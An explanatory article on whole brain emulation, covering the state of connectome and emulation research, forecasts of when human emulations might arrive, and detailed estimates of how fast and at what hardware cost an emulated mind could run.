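# Faster emulated minds: how much speed and enhancement they could gain, who would hold the resulting capability, and what it would mean for biological humans

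## What an emulated mind is, and what it means to run one faster

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind on a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, work out how its parts affect one another, and write a program that goes through the same internal steps as that brain. The running mind would be called an emulation, while a biological human's mind runs on a living brain. Nobody has made an emulation. Interest in the idea has far outpaced the science, mostly because software doesn't have some of the limits of living tissue. A faster computer would make the same mind think faster, and whoever held the file could copy it, edit it, or keep the copies that worked best.

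In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer. The patient then finds a speed control and turns it up until he thinks a thousand times faster. In a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson considered what would happen to wages and population once employers could copy a skilled worker for the price of the hardware. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the levels of detail at which one might copy a brain and estimated the scanning and computing capabilities each level would require.

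### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, so talking like a person is not enough to make a program an emulation of that person.

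A language model trained on a person's diary would pick up the person's style and opinions, and would do well on topics the diary covers. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the person would recall the event or report having no memory of it. Further training on the diary would not help the model much, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain.

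Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Neurons and their connections (synapses) might be enough, or a faithful copy might also need hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or the states of individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues set some minimum conditions. A model must include at least 90% of a brain's neurons to count as "whole brain", and they grade models on wiring, cell types, chemical signalling, time resolution and plasticity (how connections change with use). A model can meet the minimum and still be a bad copy, and researchers can judge how faithful it is only by comparing its behaviour and activity with those of the living animal.

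### What an emulation needs, and how far the work has come

To emulate a brain, researchers must record its activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring after death, and fit a model to both. The recordings show how each neuron responds and how fast. The wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. Current mapping methods destroy the brain by cutting it into very thin slices, so the recordings have to come first. The model is a large set of equations, whose unknown values researchers adjust until the model's activity matches the recordings.

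The table is current to late 2025, except for the fly's wiring, which is updated to September 2026. Its figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from a companion essay by the project's leader, Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Those for the newest fly map come from Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Activity recordings | Wiring map | Running models |
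|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About half the neurons at once, for minutes | About ten, plus a composite from 1986 | Basic crawling in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain; over 166,000 with the nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About a million neurons of the cortex | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, such as a column of 50,000 neurons |
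| Human | About 86 billion | Tiny regions, in patients | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | All neurons, with guessed wiring, at 1/120 of real time |

Critics of the field often cite the worm, which still has no working emulation even though anatomists published its wiring in 1986. One reason is that a wiring map omits some of what determines how signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated individual worm neurons with light and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the anatomy predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Another reason, as Schons points out, is that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and tracking software loses the neurons. Other groups have trained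 neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and can predict activity about 20 seconds ahead, but by the definition above that is simulation. The worm is good evidence that a wiring map alone doesn't yield a mind, but weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, since researchers have lacked the necessary data.

On 8 June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first map to join an adult fruit fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* (2026) reported. A map of the male fly, already released as a preprint, appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. The nerve cord carries commands to the legs and wings, so now that it has been mapped together with the brain, a model brain can drive a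 model body along the animal's own pathways.

In March a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had emulated more than 125,000 fly neurons in a virtual body, and said a mouse would follow within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026) noted that the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that the company had not released the new part, which linked the brain to the body. After the September map, videos spread of fly brains playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one music track and could not play others.

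Shiu's model shows how much the builders still have to assume. It gives every neuron the same electrical properties. It sets the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of synapses by a single constant, which the team found by trial and error, and makes the result positive for excitation or negative for inhibition. When the sugar-sensing neurons are switched on, activity spreads to the feeding circuits much as it does in real flies, which is impressive for such a crude model. However, most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the test, and the model does not learn. Adding free parameters can make a connectome perform tasks that no fly does. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) gives each connection one trainable number and teaches the network sums such as 38 + 45, but the resulting network is no longer a copy of a fly's.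 Stricter studies include *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which uses the June map without training, and *The cyborg fly* (2026), which reports that reflexes still work after a switch to engineered actuators but coordination needs stand-ins.

Recording neural activity is much harder in mammals. The best optical recordings follow a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second, and Schons estimates that a human brain would require 17.2 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will keep whole-brain recording of single neurons out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future. Mapping has better prospects. Its cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent small-animal projects, though mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a cost of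 about one cent per neuron. The current plan for human emulation is therefore to learn in small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then to apply that method to dead human tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

### When human emulations might arrive

Forecasts specifically for human emulations are scarce, and the most recent expert survey covers digital minds in general, meaning any computer systems capable of subjective experience. For that survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) questioned 67 researchers and forecasters. The median estimates were a 20% chance of a digital mind of any kind by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Asked which type would come first, respondents gave brain simulations, including animal ones, a median probability of 15%, compared with 50% for machine-learning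 systems. In their comments, they cited the disappointing record of large brain-simulation projects and said that emulation, if it comes at all, will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Some thought that AI could speed it up. The sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad warn.

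Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, possibly to the end of the century. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as enthusiasts hope, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows.

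An older estimate is a little later. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew 100,000 random scenarios for the progress of computers, scanning and neuroscience, and recorded when all three became good enough for emulation. Among the scenarios in which emulation arrives, half have it before 2064, a quarter before 2053, and only 2.4% before 2040. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never become powerful enough. Sandberg says the inputs were his own guesses. His estimate and Schons's are also not fully independent, because Schons consulted him and fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. Informed people seem to expect emulation around mid-century or later, if ever, but this forecast deserves only light confidence.

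On Schons's timeline, anyone who expects human-level AI before mid-century should expect it before human emulations, which would then enter a world that already has purpose-built AI (systems that developers design and train directly). Schons expects builders to pool data from many brains, so the first human model would probably be generic, without any one person's memories or personality. His date is for that generic model, so arguments about copying a brilliant engineer a thousand times depend on a further step, emulating a particular person.

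### The speed-up factor

An emulation's speed depends on how quickly a computer does its calculations. The program simulates brain activity in short time steps, calculating the state of the whole brain at the end of each. If the computer takes one millisecond to calculate a millisecond of brain activity, the emulation runs in real time. If it does the same calculation in a microsecond, the emulation runs a thousand times faster.

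The speed-up factor expresses this as a ratio:

speed-up factor = subjective time ÷ calendar time

Calendar time is what clocks in the outside world measure. Subjective time is how long a biological human would need to experience and think as much as the emulated mind does.

| Speed-up factor | One calendar second holds | One calendar day holds | One calendar year holds | One subjective year takes |
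|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 1 day | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 | 5 seconds | 5 days | 5 years | 73 days |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | About 2.7 years | 1,000 years | Under 9 hours |
| 1,000,000 | About 11.6 days | About 2,700 years | 1,000,000 years | About 32 seconds |

An emulation could also run slower than real time. At a factor of 1/120, it would experience twelve subjective minutes per calendar day. Sandberg observes that a project could finish earlier if it accepted a slow emulation, because the computing power needed falls in proportion to the speed. A fast emulation therefore needs proportionally more.

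The speedup factor applies only to thinking. If a mind running at 1,000 times human speed orders a part with one-day delivery, it waits 2.7 subjective years for the part to arrive.

### Faster, more numerous, or better in kind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a mind, or a group of minds, could outdo people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster, and the simplest example is a human emulation on fast hardware. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that now exists, as a vast and well-run research institution's might. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and also much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees, which nobody expects to prove theorems just by having more time.

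Spare computing power could run more emulations or run them faster. Sandberg notes that it could support many emulations side by side or a few very fast ones, up to the point where the hardware can no longer divide the work of one brain. A budget that pays for a thousand emulations in real time might instead pay for one at a factor of 1,000. These options are useful for different things, since a thousand emulations can hold a thousand conversations at once, while a single fast one can follow a long chain of reasoning to its end. More hardware would not improve the quality of an emulation's thinking. A faithful copy of a human brain has human abilities, and improving them would require editing or selection.

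People often treat these questions as one. For example, the claim that a laboratory of emulations would do a century of research in a year assumes a speedup of about 100, so an assessor must first ask whether a computer could run a brain that fast, and at what price per subjective year. The next questions are whether anyone would choose that speed and what living at it would be like. The assessor can then ask how much of a century's thinking would turn into results while experiments, deliveries and other people kept their old pace, and how much copying, editing and selection would add. The answers affect how few people or organisations could end up holding the capability, and how dangerous that would be for biological humans. The last question is which safeguards would work on minds that might get through years of thought in a day.

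## Estimating how fast an emulation could run, and what the speed costs

### Why a chip's clock rate is not the mind's speed

Comparing the clock rate of processors with the firing rate of neurons overstates how fast an emulation would run on real machines, yet claims that it would think a million times faster than a person often rest on this comparison. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor goes through a billion or more cycles, so the ratio is in the millions. An emulation would run that much faster than a brain if every neuron had its own processor and one cycle did all the work of one firing. In practice, a single chip simulates millions of neurons and billions of synapses, and each of them takes many operations.

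*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest brain simulation with a published speed, a simplified model of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel). Each chip ran at 1.1 billion cycles a second and held, on average, about 6 million neurons and 3.4 billion synapses. Simulating one millisecond took at least 65 milliseconds, or about 70 million cycles. The model therefore ran at most at 1/65 of real time, even though the chips' clocks were millions of times faster than any neuron.

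An emulation's speed depends on how much real time the machine needs to finish each time step for the whole brain. In each step, the chips do arithmetic, fetch data from memory and pass signals to one another, and all of them must wait for the slowest. A faster chip clock mainly speeds up the arithmetic.

### An estimate from the speed of signals

In *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson first compares how fast signals travel in brains and electronics. Nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. If travel time were the only limit, an emulation the size of a human brain could run between about one million and 300 million times faster than the original, and a smaller one could run even faster.

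Hanson then estimates how quickly a circuit could compute when a neuron should fire. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. Nobody knows how many of these cycles it would take to emulate a neuron. Hanson assumes 10,000, because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many. Dividing 10 billion by 10,000 gives an emulation that would run a million times faster than a real neuron.

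The result depends mostly on the switching time, which is that of a single experimental device. A whole processor is far slower. The chips that Lu and colleagues used run at 1.1 billion cycles a second, so 10,000 cycles take about 9 microseconds, and the speedup falls from a million to about 2,000. The calculation also assumes that every neuron has its own circuit, with everything it needs nearby, and no existing computer comes close to that for 86 billion neurons.

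Hanson argues that, up to a point, running an emulation faster doesn't raise the cost of each hour it experiences. Because a brain works in parallel, a builder can double an emulation's speed by using twice as many processors and having each simulate half as many neurons. This doubles the cost per calendar hour, but the emulation also does twice as much thinking in that hour. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed. Beyond it, each further gain in speed costs more than the last. He thinks a top cheap speed of a million times human speed is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap, and expects a lower one if they are not.

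### How large a machine an emulation needs

The other way to estimate speed is to calculate how quickly existing hardware could compute one time step. This depends on how many chips the emulation would occupy, and estimates of its requirements vary enormously. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the usual measure of computing power), and from 5 × 10^15 to about 10^28 bits of storage. The estimates of computing power span 15 orders of magnitude because it is unclear how much biological detail matters.

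Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this down with two scenarios. In the simpler one, each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires at a threshold. In the more complex one, each neuron has five electrically distinct compartments with ion channels, and its synapses weaken with use and recover over seconds. Both scenarios leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so neither emulation could form lasting memories. Such a mind might hold a conversation for a few minutes, but it could not learn a job, and speeding it up would not give it years of useful experience.

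An informal memo posted online in 2026 estimates how many chips the more complex scenario would require. The estimates are rough, and the author worked with an AI model that wrote most of the appendices containing the arithmetic. But the steps are simple enough to check, and they show which assumptions matter.

The scenario requires 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, of which 98% is for synapses. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 67 trillion FLOP/s on the irregular arithmetic that brain models need, so the computation would take about 209,000 of them. The chip's advertised speed is much higher but applies to multiplying large blocks of numbers. Memory traffic is a tighter limit. A program that reads all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, at 16 bytes each, must move 27 exabytes a second, which would take about nine million H100s.

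Most of that effort would be wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how far the synapse has recovered since the last signal. This takes about 100 operations per signal, compared with 80,000 a second for continual updating. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect savings of several orders of magnitude. They warn, however, that the benefit shrinks in dense, very active networks, that detailed neuron models are hard to convert, and that most simulation software doesn't yet support the method.

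With those savings, arithmetic would need only about 5,000 chips, but the machine must also store the state of every synapse, including the extra numbers that learning requires. The memo's estimate for this is about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing it all would take about 40,000 chips. The memo's central figure is 20,000, which assumes that builders could delete many of the weakest synapses without harm. Nobody has tested that assumption in a detailed brain model. A plausible range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation, if this level of detail is enough.

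### How much time each step allows

The more complex scenario uses a time step of 100 microseconds. At a speed-up factor of N, the machine has 100/N microseconds to compute each step. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. Updating one neuron takes about 345 operations, so each chip must perform around 1.5 billion operations per step. Using lower-precision numbers doubles the chip's speed to 130 trillion operations a second, so these operations take about 11 microseconds.

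| Speed-up factor | Time for each step | Left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None: 1 microsecond short |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None: 10 microseconds short |

A factor of 5 therefore looks feasible on this machine if the chips can process their synapses and exchange signals in the remaining 9 microseconds, but a factor of 10 does not. At a factor of 100, each step lasts about as long as one round trip across the network, which leaves no time for anything else. A measurement from a real machine supports the estimate of the round-trip time. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain simulator on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, where a message takes 1.07 microseconds per hop.

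### What adding chips would change

Memory requires at least 20,000 chips, but a richer project could buy more. Each chip would then hold fewer neurons and finish its work on them sooner, while the rest of the step would shrink less or not at all. The table assumes that neuron work divides perfectly among the chips and that everything else takes a fixed time. It compares two values for that fixed time: 9 microseconds, which is all that a factor of 5 leaves over, and 1 microsecond, which is roughly a single network hop. The prices assume a typical cloud rate of $2 per chip per hour.

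| Chips | Neuron work per step | Factor if the rest takes 9 microseconds | Cost per subjective hour | Factor if the rest takes 1 microsecond | Cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 11 microseconds | 5 | $8,000 | 8 | $4,800 |
| 40,000 | 5.5 microseconds | 7 | $11,600 | 15 | $5,200 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 microseconds | 10 | $40,000 | 48 | $8,400 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.11 microseconds | 11 | $364,000 | 90 | $44,000 |

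With the slower network, using ten times as many chips only doubles the speed, so each subjective hour costs five times as much. With the faster one, cost stays roughly proportional to speed up to a factor of about 15, then rises faster than speed. This hardware also has a top cheap speed, in Hanson's sense, but it is closer to ten than to a million.

On real machines, speed rises less than in proportion to the hardware added. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding nodes (individual computers in a cluster). For a whole-brain model, going from 4,608 nodes to 18,432 kept 94% of the ideal gain, so four times the hardware ran about 3.8 times as fast. A half-brain model did nearly as well up to 9,216 nodes, but the next doubling made it only about one and a half times as fast, because each node had too little arithmetic left to do while messages were being exchanged.

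Geometry explains part of this. If each chip holds a cube of brain tissue, most connections stay inside the cube, and only those crossing its surface need the network. Halving the cube's edge divides its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so messages make up a growing share of the work as the cubes shrink. The messages are also too small to use the network efficiently. In the Shenzhen simulation they averaged 357 bytes, while links of this kind reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes.

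Part of the network limit is less strict than it looks, however, because signals in a brain take time to arrive, and a simulator can use that delay to send messages early. Feng and colleagues found an average delay of 75.7 time steps between a neuron firing and the signal taking effect on another processor. At a speedup of 100, with steps of one microsecond, a typical message would have about 75 microseconds to cross the network. Signals on the shortest connections would still have to arrive within a step or two. If builders could keep those connections on the same chip, the time for a single round trip would no longer limit the speed, and speedups somewhat above 100 might be possible at a very high price.

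### How fast brain simulations run today

Measured speeds are far below both estimates. The table shows some of the largest simulations surveyed in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), along with the paper's own. A computing time above one second means the model runs slower than real time.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Time step | Computing time per second of brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
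| Spiking network, K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 0.1 ms | 2,481 seconds |
| Network wired by distance, K computer | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 0.1 ms | 322 seconds |
| Macaque-based network, Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 1 ms | 388 seconds |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | Not given | 0.1 ms | 416 seconds |
| Cat-scale cerebellum, Shoubu | 1 billion | Not given | 1 ms | 0.78 seconds |
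| Human-scale brain, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1 ms | 65 to 119 seconds |

Of these simulations, only the cat-scale cerebellum ran faster than real time. The cerebellum is easy to divide among processors because it has a regular, repeating structure and comparatively few synapses per neuron. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) also reports faster-than-real-time simulation of a small local circuit of the cortex, with every synapse represented, on a single conventional computer.

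The usual figure of 1/120 of real time for the human-scale model comes from its busiest setting, in which neurons fired about 30 times a second on average and one second of brain time took 118.8 seconds to simulate. At 15 firings a second it took 78.8 seconds, and at 7 it took 65. All of these figures are too optimistic for emulation because the model was simplified. It used integrate-and-fire neurons, no signal delays and no learning, and gave cortical neurons about 1,000 inputs each, where a real one may have 10,000. Its time step was also ten times longer than the memo's. After one simulated second, its neurons' voltages already differed by about 5% from those computed with a much finer step, and the error grows with time.

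CerebroSim is newer and larger, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes. Feng and colleagues report a computing time of about 48 minutes but not how much brain time it covered, so readers can't calculate the speed-up factor from the paper. The machine sustained 24.4 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of the nodes' peak. Both groups say that memory and communication limit these simulations, which is consistent with the low figure.

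CerebroSim can save memory by not storing its synapses. The model draws its connections at random from statistical rules, so the program can regenerate a synapse from the same random seed whenever a signal has to cross it. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. An emulation couldn't do the same, because its synapses hold what one particular person has learned and no seed would reproduce them.

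Neuromorphic chips, which build neurons directly into circuits, are the best evidence that much higher speeds are possible. BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons but run about 1,000 times faster. But each chip has only 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, so a human brain would need about 170 million chips for its neurons and more than a billion for its synapses. Nobody knows whether that many chips could exchange signals fast enough to keep their speed. The Hala Point system, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, is much larger, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the brain's neurons would take about 75 of these systems, and matching its synapses would take more than 1,300.

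### Why the estimates differ, and what could close the gap

The speedup estimates of a million and five differ by a factor of 200,000, and much of the difference comes from the assumed circuits. Replacing Hanson's fastest switch with an ordinary chip's clock accounts for a factor of about 600. Most of the remaining factor of several hundred arises because each chip in the memo's machine handles millions of neurons and then has to wait for the network. Hanson's guess of 10,000 cycles per firing is less of a problem. The five-compartment neuron needs about 70,000 operations in 20 milliseconds, and a dedicated circuit could do many of those at once, though it would also have to handle about 2,000 synapses.

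Simpler neuron models would speed up an emulation, but only up to a point. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an integrate-and-fire neuron can take as few as 4 operations per millisecond, while a detailed one can take over a thousand. With the simplest type, the 11 microseconds of neuron work would almost disappear, but the chips would still need time to exchange messages, which would limit 20,000 networked chips to around 100 times real time. A time step of one millisecond could raise that limit tenfold if the mind tolerated the errors. It is unknown whether a person's thinking would survive either simplification. An emulation might instead need more detail, with hundreds of compartments per neuron, which would push the speed well below real time.

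A more radical option is distillation, training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full emulation does. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain at its tasks, hundreds of times less than even the event-driven emulation needs. His estimate is for matching the brain's abilities, which is easier than copying a particular person. A distilled network might well capture someone's next few seconds of behaviour. To capture how the person learns and changes over a year, the builders might have to generate training data by running the full emulation through that year. At 5 times biological speed, this would take 73 days and cost about $70 million. A network trained only on behaviour would also be a simulation in the sense used earlier, and might not contain the person's memories.

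Running an emulation at least thousands of times faster than a brain would probably require new hardware, with each neuron's memory beside the circuit that uses it. The hardware would also have to be small enough for signals to cross it in time. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross a real brain, an emulation running 15,000 times faster has under 0.7 microseconds for the same trip. An electronic signal can travel about 100 metres in that time, the length of a large data hall. At a million times faster, the emulation has 10 nanoseconds and the signal can travel only 1.5 metres, so all the hardware would have to fit in a space about the size of a wardrobe.

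That raises the problem of heat. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw 14 megawatts to run one mind at a factor of 5. If each subjective second took the same energy at a factor of a million, the mind would use 2.8 terawatts, not far below the world's average electricity output. A machine the size of a wardrobe could not shed that much heat, so the energy used per operation would first have to fall enormously.

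Physics leaves some room for computers to use less energy. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least a tiny amount of heat, called the Landauer limit. Present chips use billions of times more than that for each operation, though an operation erases many bits. Sandberg found that if past gains in efficiency continue, computers will approach the limit some time after 2050. Further progress would need "reversible" computing, which avoids erasing information. Extreme cooling helps little, because going from room temperature to 3 degrees above absolute zero lowers the limit by only a factor of 100, and the cooling itself takes energy. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulations use far more energy than a living brain, and in a few they use more than the world's electricity production.

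The memo's estimate is therefore the better guide to emulations on hardware like today's. On that estimate, they would run at about human speed, perhaps five times faster, and at most a few tens of times faster with a much larger budget and a very good network. Hanson's factor of a million is what electronics might eventually allow, and no known law rules it out. But anyone who relies on even a factor of 1,000 is assuming a brain-sized version of a kind of machine that so far has only hundreds of neurons per chip, and relying on a million means also assuming a revolution in energy use.

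### What a subjective hour costs

Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 per calendar hour, which is also the price of a subjective hour if the emulation runs in real time. At five times real-time speed, a subjective hour costs $8,000. Both prices would double if builders needed all 40,000 chips.

Up to that point, speed is nearly free. The builders have to rent the whole machine to hold the mind in memory, but in real time its chips spend only 11 of every 100 microseconds updating neurons. Running the emulation faster uses time the chips would otherwise spend idle. The extra electricity is a minor expense, since even at full power the chips would use about $1,400 worth an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Once the chips are fully busy, going faster requires more of them, and Hanson's rule that cost rises with speed applies. Early emulations would have a strong financial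 reason to run at the speed that keeps their chips fully busy, though other considerations would also affect the choice.

The number of chips in the world limits how many such minds could exist. If each mind needs 20,000 chips, a 2025 projection of AI hardware, measured in H100 equivalents, implies the following totals.

| End of year | H100 equivalents | Emulations if they used every chip | Emulations on 1% of the chips |
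|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

These are illustrations, because no emulation could exist by then, but they show how few people could own one at first if hardware stayed scarce. Emulations would also compete with purpose-built AI for the same chips. By the memo's estimate, 20,000 H100s could serve 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once.

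A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. An emulation of that person running at five times human speed would cost 40 times as much per subjective hour and 200 times as much per hour of real time. The price of the hardware would have to halve about 5.3 times to close the 40-fold gap, and about 7.6 times to close the 200-fold gap.

How long that takes depends on which part of the hardware determines the price. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by a factor of 1.4. They also compare the memory capacity of two leading supercomputers. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes in 2004, and El Capitan in the United States had 540 times as much in 2024. These are trends in performance, so the table assumes that a machine's price stays constant as its performance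 improves.

| If the price follows | Time to halve | 40-fold gap closes in | 200-fold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak computing speed | 1.3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Memory capacity | 2.2 years | 12 years | 17 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3 years | 16 years | 23 years |
| Links between chips | 4.1 years | 22 years | 32 years |

The memory capacity row is the most relevant, because memory determines the size of the machine. Starting from 2026, its trend gives a date between about 2038 and 2043. The faster trend in computing speed would give a date several years too early.

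On the timelines described earlier, human emulations would not arrive until after that. If the first one ran in the late 2040s and memory had kept improving at the same pace for 20 years, the $8,000 hour would cost about $15 and the $40,000 hour about $74. Emulations would be uneconomic at today's prices, but those prices are a poor guide to what they would cost on arrival. Purpose-built AI would also have benefited from 20 years of falling hardware prices, so an emulation that cost less than a human professional might still cost more than using AI for the same work.

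Sandberg's scenarios support the same point with a wider range of outcomes. He calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy when emulation first becomes possible, assuming that an emulation would be competitive with a person at roughly that price. In 56% of the scenarios where emulation succeeds, computing power is the last requirement to be met, and a million dollars buys at most one emulation and sometimes only a thousandth of one. In the others, scanning or neuroscience comes last, so computers have had more time to improve. A million dollars may then buy thousands of emulations, or billions in extreme cases, and the owners could spend the surplus on speed if the hardware allowed it. Sandberg doubts how much weight the extreme cases deserve, since they depend on the brain turning out to be unexpectedly simple. But a long delay in neuroscience, even if it looked like failure,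 would make the first emulations cheaper and perhaps much faster.

### Why slowing down eventually stops saving money

The cost of memory also limits how slowly it makes sense to run an emulation. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, sets out Hanson's reasoning. Halving a mind's speed halves the computing it uses per calendar hour, but its memories take up the same space. Slowing down therefore saves very little once memory costs more than computing, so the slowest emulations should run at about the speed where the two costs are equal. Using prices and brain estimates from 2015, Hanson put that speed between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle value of 10^-10, at which a mind would experience one year for every ten billion calendar years.

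On the memo's machine, slowing an emulation down saves almost nothing, even if it starts at human speed, because it occupies 20,000 chips whether it is thinking or not. To save money by running slowly, the owner would have to keep the mind on cheap disks most of the time and let many minds take turns on one set of chips. Storing 3.5 petabytes costs about $70,000 a month, or $96 an hour, at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month. If computing costs $8,000 per subjective hour, storage would cost as much as computing at about 1/80 of human speed, ignoring the time and cost of moving the mind on and off the chips. An owner who bought the disks outright might lower that break-even speed to a few thousandths or ten-thousandths of human speed.

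That is still far above Hanson's range. Hanson assumed that computing and memory would keep getting cheaper at similar rates, but between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan, computing power grew about 80 times more than memory did. If the pattern continues, storage will make up a growing share of the cost, and the slowest economical speed will rise. Stopping an emulation and storing it on a disk would be a cheaper way to keep it for centuries than running it slowly.

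## Choosing a speed, and living at it

An hour of an emulation's thought would cost about the same at any speed up to Hanson's "top cheap speed", so an owner could pick whatever speed suits the work. Hanson lists seven considerations that would affect the choice.

### What the work demands

An emulation controlling a body or machine needs to react about as fast as that body or machine can move. Human limbs naturally swing and vibrate over a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are similar. Faster reactions would sometimes help, but not often enough to justify a faster brain. Smaller bodies move more quickly and need faster minds, while a mind steering a cargo ship would gain little from thinking faster than a human pilot.

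Minds that talk to each other often would want to run at similar speeds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects speeds to bunch around a few standard values, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, and emulations that deal with biological humans all day would stay near human speed. Signals also take time to travel, so the farther apart two minds are, the lower the speed at which they would start to notice the delay.

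Other considerations favour going faster. A company would speed up a project if it were racing a rival, or if the project might otherwise take a large part of the economy's doubling time. In a negotiation, the faster side can think through more replies before it answers, and Hanson expects leaders to run fast for the same reason. If both sides speed up equally, neither gains an edge and both spend more on thinking.

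Speed can also replace coordination. Two emulations doing related jobs have to keep explaining things to each other, while one running twice as fast could do both jobs alone. It would probably be less skilled at one of them and would lose time switching, but this may be worthwhile when the jobs are tightly connected. Hanson suggests that one very fast programmer might spend a whole subjective career on a single piece of software. At 1,000 times human speed, a forty-year career would take less than 15 calendar days.

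Rest is the last of the seven. Suppose an emulation works twelve hours of each subjective day, as Hanson thinks likely, and spends the other twelve asleep or at leisure. If it rests at eight times its working speed, its colleagues wait only an hour and a half while it takes its full twelve hours off, and it is at work 89% of the time instead of half.

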